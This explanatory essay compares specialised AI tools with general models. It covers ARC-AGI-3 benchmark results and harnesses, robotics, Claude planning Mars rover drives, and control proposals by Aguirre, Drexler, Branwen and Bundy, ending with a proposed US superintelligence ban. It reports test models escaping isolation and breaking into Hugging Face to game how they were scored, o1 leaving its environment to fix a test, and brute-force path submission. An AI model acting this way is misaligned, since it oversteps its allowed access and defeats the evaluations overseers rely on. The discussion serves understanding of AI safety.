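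| The general model makes one more error per 100 uses, and each error costs $10 | 1.33 million |
| The tool makes one more error per 100 uses, and each error costs $10 | Never |

Errors can easily cost more than computing. One extra error in every 100 uses adds an average of $0.10 per use, which is twice the general model's price.

As general models get cheaper, it makes more sense to ask them directly, but as they get better at writing software, it also becomes worthwhile to build tools for much smaller jobs. In this example, the second effect is larger.

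The tool must also last long enough to repay the cost of building it. At 10,000 uses a day, it would take about 13 months to reach 4.04 million uses. If the job changes every year and each change requires a full rebuild for $200,000, the tool never pays for itself, because it saves only about $179,000 a year in running costs. If each change requires only a $20,000 revision, the tool pays for itself in about 15 months.

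A combined system can keep most of the savings. Suppose the tool tries every case first and passes the 5% it cannot handle to the general model. The average cost per use is $0.001 + (5% × $0.05) = $0.0035, so 10 million uses cost $237,000 including both set-ups, compared with $502,000 for the general model alone. This relies on the tool recognising the cases it can't handle. If it returns a wrong answer without warning, the general model never receives the case.

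## How well do current AI systems cope with environments they have never seen?

The best AI systems can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, if the software around them keeps their earlier reasoning. They still fail most levels of another set of puzzles with hidden rules, and robots in unfamiliar homes have trouble with ordinary drawers and cupboards.

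Most of the evidence about games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The test follows the view of the foundation's co-founder François Chollet that intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills, so it counts how many moves a player needs the first time it plays each game.

### A game with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of 135 small games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. AI models are told that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not how to win.

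The games' designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, so general knowledge is of little use. They also considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

In a public game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A player has to do four things:

1. Explore, by pressing keys to find out what each one does.
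2. Form a model, by noticing that the way the container is facing decides which side gets the paint.
3. Find the goal, by guessing that the pattern in the top left corner is the one to copy.
4. Plan which turns and dips will produce that pattern, and in what order.

Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and two never got past the second.

### What a score means

For each level that an AI system completes, it gets:

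level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many would score 1%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

In April, ARC Prize changed how it scores ARC-AGI-3. The baseline had been the second-best human player, and no level could score more than 100%. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline is now the median player and the limit is 115%, so a very efficient performance on one level can make up for a slightly inefficient one on another. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

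ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so the last level of a six-level game is worth 6/21 of the total. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many actions on levels 4 and 5, and fails level 6. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5) / 21, or about 39%, although it completed five of the six levels.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over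 90% therefore greatly overstates human performance. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed it, so a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would achieve.

### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model reached 1% when the test came out. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, while Alberto noted that its predecessor had scored only 0.43%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%.

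From September, the foundation published two kinds of score. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and each model chooses which notes to keep. A "provider adapter" instead uses the memory features that the model's maker offers to its customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for that model. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that its successor was the first to reach 100%, though users were also complaining about the new model's failures. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the foundation's results of 4 December, including the lower score without the adapter:

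| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March figure uses the revised scoring rule. Under the original rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

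With the adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so its high score did not come from trying everything. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

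People are still far cheaper than AI systems on these games. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

Specialised systems can also score highly. In the foundation's competition, where teams may build systems specially for these games, the winner scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness is close to this, although the competition uses a different set of private games.

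### What the harness contributes

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two causes in the standard harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its brief notes and a record of past moves. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the text could hold only about 42 grids.

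OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The 38.3% is not directly comparable with the official 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.2%, although news reports compared them, because both of those scores come from the harder semi-private games.

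The adapter that took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% has the same two features. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the test conditions differed. But the title overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had both features when it scored 38.3% on the easier games, so most of the remaining improvement must come from the model. On the standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

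Chollet rejects harnesses that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the foundation reports them and their cost. That distinction seems right. Human testers could remember their thoughts from a moment earlier, so the adapter gives a better idea of what the whole system can do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, although it can suit one company's model better than another's.

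If a harness includes strategies for these particular games, however, people have already done part of the work. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of a game called tr87, compared with 0% without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

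*ARC-AGI-3* treats this as proof that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, but the evidence is weaker than that. The harness did carry over to at least one new game, tr87, which was not among the three the researchers had worked with. The game bp35 is also hard for people. Only two of 14 finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87.

GPT-6 Astra can also build some of these aids for itself. ARC Prize let it write and run programs while playing a maze game with guards. The model first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Together these programs amount to a world model of the game.

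### A correct rule in a false picture

Models from a few months earlier often worked out what a key did but not what the game was about. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that both scored under 1%. Other AI models analysed the attempts first, and a person checked the findings.

In the painting game, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%. ARC Prize calls this failure "true local effect, false world model" and found it more often than any other kind. Waymo's car in San Antonio did something comparable when it detected water that might be too deep and kept driving.

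The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Completing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken idea of how a game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions even though it wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets because that had seemed to work before. A score based only on completed levels would not have revealed that the model misunderstood the first one.

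Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any of them. Their scores of 0.18% and 0.43% do not show this difference in how they failed, which would matter to anyone relying on such a system.

### Did the models practise on similar puzzles?

The games were meant to show how models handle situations their developers had not prepared for. But once a test is public, developers can generate many similar puzzles and train on them without seeing the private ones. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier tests, which used still pictures. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code in its reasoning, with green as 3 and magenta as 6, although nobody had given it the code or told it which test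 it was taking.

Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Anthropic has not explained its improvement. Testing the same models on different puzzles can help investigate it. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of games in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover what makes a path valid. Each of the 17 private games has 20 levels. The first five mostly teach the rules, and the rest are larger and need more planning. The models kept notes on the rules they suspected, but could not run programs. The scoring formula is nearly the same as in ARC-AGI-3, but the human baseline comes from members of the research team.

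None of the 18 models solved more than 24% of the levels. The scores of four of them show how differently the two tests record progress:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

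Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but only a third higher on the first five Witness levels. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and 1.2 times as high on those levels. One would expect this pattern if the newer models had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

Other explanations are possible. The Witness games describe the board in text, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 must interpret a raw grid. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text with a raw grid, Opus 4.8's score fell by half and Opus 5's hardly changed. With a minimal harness like the one for ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 11.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 3.3. So part of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from reading the grid better rather than from discovering rules better. The newer models are also much further ahead over all 20 Witness levels, where the four models finish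 in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3.

This argument had already begun in July, over an early version of Witness. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on a particular type of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad result could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness generally, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

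Practice on puzzles may teach a model general skills. Ning and colleagues trained a small model on 22 other games and tested it on the private ones, whose rules were new to it. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four reasoning tests, including one on breaking ciphers. The effect is real but small, and a developer with far more puzzles and computing power might get a larger one.

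The newer models are therefore better at handling unfamiliar rules, but the rise from under 1% to 100% overstates the improvement. Discovering the rules is still the hard part. On eight public Witness games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 without help, 63.6 with general advice about testing ideas, and 97.8 when the researchers told it the rules. A much smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could not use the rules well even when it had them.

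Tools can hide this difficulty. Opus 5 scored 68.1 on the private games with a harness that let it write programs, and 30.6 without it. In some levels, its programs found the correct path by submitting several until one worked. Without the levels it solved this way, its score was 55.3. This method is fine in a puzzle, where a wrong path does no damage.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Success in games is weak evidence that a system will succeed in the physical world. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The game does not change while the model computes its next move, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. In a kitchen, a robot may pick up a wet cup once and drop it on the second attempt. If progress on one set of grid puzzles shrinks so much on another, it probably shrinks further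 in a kitchen. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because the models that score highest on ARC-AGI-3 are usually not the ones that control robot arms.

Robots can do some short, well-practised chores in homes they have never entered. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five jobs, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag. The models averaged a 90% success rate in new places with new objects. Each model is a specialised tool that works in an unfamiliar home because the job stays the same.

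In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested whether wheeled, two-armed robots could tidy rooms in homes that were not in the training data. Its model learned from about 100 other homes, along with other robots' movements and material from the web, and then put away dishes and clothes in the new homes. Performance improved as the number of training homes grew, until it was close to that of a model that had also trained in the test homes. The remaining mistakes often had physical causes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles, cupboards that were hard to open, or the robot's own arm hiding the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

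Small failures add up over a long chore. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and a robot cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step chore only 35% of the time. The winning system in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household chores in simulation, was based on π0.5 and scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished work.

### Planning a drive on Mars

A household robot can wait for its owner to help, but people cannot control a Mars rover live because a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way at the planet's average distance of about 225 million km. NASA's Perseverance rover has a top speed of about 4 cm a second, so it could travel about 60 m between sending a picture and receiving a correction. People therefore plan its route in advance, and software on the rover steers around rocks along the way.

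In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave route planning for the Perseverance rover to Anthropic's Claude. The model studied orbital images and data on ground slope, then wrote a series of points for the rover to drive through. The engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

These two drives are better evidence than success in a game that a general model can be useful in an unfamiliar physical place, although two is a very small sample. The arrangement also removed much of the danger, because Claude had plenty of time, people checked its plan, and a specialised system did the steering. In one of their few changes, the engineers planned a narrow stretch between sand ripples in finer detail, because ground-level photographs, which Claude did not have, showed the ripples clearly.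 Soft sand had permanently trapped an earlier rover, Spirit, in 2009.

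## Is it safer to use specialised tools wherever they would do?

A specialised tool is usually safer than a general system for a job that both can do, provided people do not rely on it for other jobs. Much of the extra safety comes from how little the tool can do, so a general system can gain some of that safety if people restrict its actions.

### What a fixed task makes possible

Engineers can test a machine against a list of conditions if its task never changes. Suppose they check a crane's limiter at 20 boom lengths, 15 boom angles and four rope arrangements. That makes 1,200 combinations, few enough to test them all. An AI agent that picks one of 20 actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences from each starting situation, so engineers can test only a tiny sample.

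A sample can still support a guarantee if it resembles real use. The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to fatal crashes works for other failures too. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in a million uses, its makers need about 3 million tests in a row without a failure. They could run that many on a machine that inspects bottle caps. But if users ask an agent to book a flight one day and repair a database the next, nobody knows what 3 million typical tests would look like.

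A fixed task also limits the kinds of harm a machine can do. A faulty load limiter can let a crane tip over and kill somebody, but it cannot empty a bank account, as an agent with a company's passwords could. A fixed task does not limit the amount of harm, since a very simple program that controls a dam could flood a valley.

Testing a general agent can itself be dangerous. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was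 scored. Either way, they pursued a good result in a way their makers had not foreseen. Testers therefore have to secure the test as well as design it, and cannot take a high score as proof that an agent did the task as intended.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful but riskier. He would forbid full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has all three. Keep The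 Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines it as AI that can do essentially all human mental work at least as well as top experts.

Aguirre's "Tool AI" covers more than specialised tools, since it can include a general model as long as people have guaranteed control of it. NASA's engineers used Claude, a general model, as a tool in this sense when they had it plan a drive on Mars, because they checked the plan before the rover moved. Waymo's cars have autonomy and skill but little generality. Aguirre thinks such systems need a major effort to manage, and the cars' trouble with floods and road works fits that view.

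Guaranteed control requires that people make the important decisions, and that whatever the system does by itself has a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will supply some of these guarantees, for instance that people can always shut a program down. Such a proof covers only the property it states, so proving that an off switch works doesn't ensure that people will notice in time that they need it.

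Aguirre argues that humanity would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of AGI. AlphaFold is a good example for him because biologists still decide what to do with its predictions. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real drawback, but he argues that people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely. The US think tank ITIF (2026) gives more weight to the drawbacks of delay, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and make life cheaper for American families.

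Neither side estimates how much of the benefit depends on having all three properties at once. Suppose AGI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and rushing would bring it five years sooner. Waiting would mean 50 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a 0.6% chance of killing all 8 billion has about the same expected death toll. The choice in this example depends on how likely rushing is to kill everyone, and nobody knows how to measure that probability.

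Aguirre thinks tools could do harm by helping people make chemical weapons, run scams or manipulate one another, and by putting many people out of work. He thought these risks were probably manageable for systems about as powerful as the best of early 2025. Developers have since released much more capable systems, which that judgement doesn't cover.

### General capability from bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a way to have general capability without a single general machine. Its "comprehensive AI services" are a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. The collection is general because some of its services develop new ones.

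Suppose a hospital needs to translate letters into a language that no existing service covers. Using the stages of development that Drexler lists, the work might go like this:

1. People choose the task and describe what a good translation must do.
2. A design service proposes a system, and a training service trains it.
3. A testing service checks its translations, and people decide whether to accept it.
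4. The hospital starts using it.
5. Reports of mistakes go back to the development services, which produce an improved version.

The hospital ends up with a translator whose only task is to translate the next letter. Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. The translator may need to know a great deal, because a letter about a kidney transplant is hard to translate without knowing some medicine. Drexler doesn't see this as an obstacle, because engineers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge.

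Bounded services can become dangerous when people combine them. A service that finds flaws in software and another that writes programs are both useful to a hospital's security staff, but adding a third program that chooses targets could turn them into a system that carries out attacks. Drexler concedes that his services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. Mistakes also accumulate from one service to the next, as they do over the steps of a robot's chore. However, engineers can inspect what passes between services much more easily than what happens inside one large model.

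AI companies have followed this design only in part. Their general models use specialised programs, but the leading companies sell one model for thousands of jobs, partly because a general model is cheaper for jobs that rarely come up.

### Will systems that act displace systems that advise?

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks competition will defeat any attempt to keep AI in an advisory role. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is his reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. "Tool" here means a system that only advises, however broad its knowledge.

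Branwen argues on economic grounds that the person becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a trading firm's program needs 10 seconds to choose a trade and an employee needs another 10 to approve it. If the program becomes ten times as fast, the total falls only from 20 seconds to 11. A rival that uses the same faster program without an employee's approval takes 1 second.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a chess program helps each human player, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

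Branwen also argues that systems able to act will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a system comparing two drugs may need fewer patients if it can choose whom to test next, based on where it is least certain, than if it has to use old hospital records. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best adviser, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. But this proof is about the best possible agent. A real one has to learn when not to act, and while it is learning, its wrong actions may do more damage than wrong advice would.

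The economic argument is convincing for trading, where a second can decide who gets the profit. It is much weaker for a Mars rover, because NASA had no competitor to beat and a few hours of checking was a minor delay compared with losing the rover. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to continue. Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions. Both could be right, since a firm that must trade within a second can still take a week to decide which markets to enter.

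*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the stronger claim that developers cannot keep AI models docile just by wishing to, because training them to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The Hugging Face break-in is a far more serious example. But the companies were trying to build agents, so neither incident settles what would happen to a model trained only to advise.

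In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) sees an unavoidable trade-off between autonomy and control. People want a machine that surpasses them and needs no supervision, but they also want it to remain a tool. The trade-off looks less severe in Waymo's fleet, where the cars steer themselves and the company decides where they may go. But Bruiger is mainly concerned with machines that have their own values, and a driverless car has none that could conflict with the company's.

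Keeping a person in charge also achieves little if the person always follows the tool's advice. Branwen points out that drivers who follow the same navigation app into a side street can cause a traffic jam there, even though the app only gives advice.

### Problems that nobody foresaw

A common argument for building general systems is that nobody can foresee every problem and have a tool ready for it. One answer is that unforeseen problems call for adaptability, which does not always require general intelligence. Bacteria, for example, adapt extremely well to new drugs without it. Another is that people already have general intelligence and can build new tools as problems appear, increasingly with the help of AI models that write software.

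Both answers depend on having time to respond and being able to tolerate early failures. Bacteria adapt to a drug only after it has killed most of them. If an unknown fungus attacks wheat, researchers may have months to study it and train a program to recognise it in photographs, so specialised tools could well be enough. If a thousand AI agents attack a hospital's network in a way nobody has seen before, the staff may have minutes. A general system might be the only defender fast enough, unless the hospital can disconnect its computers and work on paper until experts arrive.

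A general defender would pose a risk of its own, because it would need wide access to the network it protects. If it mistook an ordinary software update for an attack, it could shut down the hospital by itself.

### Narrow machines that people trust too far

The computer scientist Alan Bundy argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the real danger comes from machines that are too stupid. He thinks people who mistake a Go program's skill for general intelligence will then rely on such systems for tasks the systems cannot do. One of his examples is a medical program that recommends the wrong treatment because the patient has a disease outside its range.

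A diagnostic program might divide 100% probability among the ten diseases it covers. If a patient has an eleventh disease, the program still has to divide the 100% among its ten, and it may give 90% to pneumonia. Tests on patients with the ten covered diseases would not expose this problem. A list of test conditions therefore protects people only if something keeps the machine within those conditions.

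Bundy proposes giving each machine a model of its own limits, so that it can warn its users or ask for help. The medical program could compare each patient with those in its training data and refer the unusual ones to a doctor. But recognising an unusual case can take wider knowledge than handling the normal ones. Some general ability might therefore make a narrow tool safer, particularly if the general part can only raise an alarm.

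Bundy's most alarming example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence plan of 1983. Satellites were to detect Soviet missile launches and lasers were to destroy the missiles within seconds, which left no time for a person to decide. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who warned that a false alarm could start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken the rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to stop any retaliation. If a system checked for missiles once a second and gave a false alarm only once in a billion checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would still be about 3%.

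Such a system would have had autonomy and speed but no generality, so a machine can be catastrophic without having all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre allows for this when he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is not inherently safe either. By both men's reasoning, the plan's worst feature was that it removed the people who could have stopped it.

Bundy also argued that worrying about very intelligent machines distracts people from the stupid ones. This was easier to defend in 2017 than after the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents did damage because they were skilful. His warning about misplaced trust also applies to general models, since users often cannot tell where the models' competence ends.

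### Drawing the line in law

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which has not passed it. The Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

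Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, described superintelligence in two different ways within a month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. A model that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few would fit only the first description. Chen and colleagues, who believe that current AI already has human-level general intelligence, would presumably place today's best models under the first.

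The Act would also ban any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe traits that include the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
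- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

These traits do not separate specialised tools from general systems. A program that could do nothing but design nerve agents would be illegal. Drexler proposed his collection of services partly as a safer alternative to a single powerful agent, but it would probably be illegal too, because it depends on automating AI research.

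Casar said that the Act would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Load limiters, automatic brakes and chess engines have none of the five traits above on any ordinary reading, so they would presumably stay legal. It is less clear whether a large general model that answers doctors' questions would, because the same model may also be able to write AI software or break into a computer.

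Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Act would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors say that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Another objection is that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

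Going by the sponsors' own description, Reason is right that the Act would cover existing models. The sponsors may intend this, since Casar said the Act would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities. The new department would also supervise the removal of such capabilities, which suggests that a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

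Enforcement would face the same testing problem. An inspector can show that a general model is able to hack by watching it do so, but to show that it can't, the inspector would have to rule out every prompt, harness and combination of tools that might bring out the ability. The inspector could establish that a load limiter can't hack just by checking its inputs and outputs.

In November, Casar called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI that then does the same. He described it as a priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. The bill would first have to define the term, which the September Act uses once without defining it, according to Reason.
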